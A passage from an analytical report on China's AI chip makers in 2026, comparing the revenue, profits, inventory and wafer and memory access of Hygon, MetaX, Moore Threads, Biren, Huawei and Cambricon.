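| MetaX (forecast) | January–September | 2.54–3.11 billion | 106% to 151% | 0.59–0.72 billion |
| Moore Threads | January–June | 1.74 billion | 147% | loss of 0.01 billion |
| Biren | January–June | about 1.2 billion | nearly 2,000% | – |

Hygon has more revenue than Cambricon, but part of it comes from general server processors. Its profit fell 6% between the second and third quarters even though revenue rose 16%, 中国证券报 reported. Like Cambricon, it was building up inventory, which rose 39% in the first nine months of the year to 8.9 billion yuan, while its operations used 2.4 billion yuan of cash, according to Ge. The balance of customers' advance payments fell from 2 billion yuan to 12 million yuan over the same period, as Hygon filled the orders. On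 16 October its chairman, Li Jun, proposed that the company buy back 500 million to 800 million yuan of its shares to support confidence.

MetaX, which former AMD engineers founded in 2020, made the clearest turn to profit. It listed in Shanghai in December 2025 and lost 99 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, Peddie reports. Its forecast for the first nine months of 2026 implies a combined profit of roughly 690 million to 820 million yuan in the second and third quarters.

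Moore Threads earned more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 and almost broke even. It has been listed in Shanghai since 2025 and plans a second listing in Hong Kong, TrendForce reported. The Hong Kong listing would raise money for chip development and advance payments to suppliers.

Biren, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, grew the fastest. Hart gives its first-half revenue as $183.9 million, up nearly 2,000%. That increase implies revenue of only about $9 million a year earlier, so the percentage is large mainly because Biren started small. Its revenue is still only a fifth of Cambricon's.

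The shortage has helped these companies find customers. In May, Biren's managers said that Chinese cloud companies were keen to test new domestic GPUs because they lacked the computing power to meet demand, Eastmoney reported. Some of those customers may return to larger suppliers when chips become easier to get, but others will stay if they have already adapted their software.

### Competition for wafers and memory

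The main Chinese designers share SMIC's most advanced production lines. While those lines are full, a designer can increase its output only by getting more working chips from each wafer or by getting wafers from SMIC that another designer wanted.

Huawei has the best position in this competition. It is SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips, has its own source of HBM, and planned to add two dedicated factories in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Ma reported that SMIC has been shifting capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand grew faster than other customers' demand. The shift does little for Cambricon, because its main competitors for wafers are also Chinese.

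Investors expect Huawei's monthly capacity for its 950 and 960 chips to rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000, and perhaps to several times that figure, Zhao Xi, an investment director in Shanghai, told Yicai Global. An extra 100,000 chips a month would equal Cambricon's shipments for the whole first half of the year. Zhao was explaining a rally in the shares of Huawei's suppliers, so these expectations are weak evidence of future production. But if SMIC had to supply even part of such an increase from its existing lines, smaller chip designers would get fewer wafers.

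Memory suppliers have most of the bargaining power. CXMT, China's main hope for domestic HBM, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). That is about 34 times Cambricon's revenue for the quarter. CXMT attributed the increase to higher output and rising prices for ordinary memory, which is in short supply. It therefore gives up profitable sales of ordinary memory whenever it uses capacity for HBM, where its yield is still low. It has also signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers, which could leave less for companies that order later.

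Cambricon and Hygon together held more than 20 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September. Stockpiling makes sense during a shortage because companies that can pay early get parts first. It probably also makes the shortage worse for Moore Threads and Biren, which have less money.

### How far the claim holds

The claim is right about Huawei. It ships more than four times as many cards as any other Chinese supplier, probably earns more than half of all Chinese AI chip revenue, and has better access to wafers and memory than its rivals. Its lead should last through 2027 unless it has serious problems producing the 950DT.

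Cambricon is one of the biggest winners in profit and, among the larger suppliers, in growth, but not in volume. Its 2026 revenue will probably be only about a tenth of the total Morgan Stanley expects for all Chinese suppliers. Its position is also much less secure than Huawei's. T-Head already ships more cards than Cambricon and has Alibaba as a guaranteed customer. Cambricon depends on ByteDance, which is buying from its competitors and developing its own chip.
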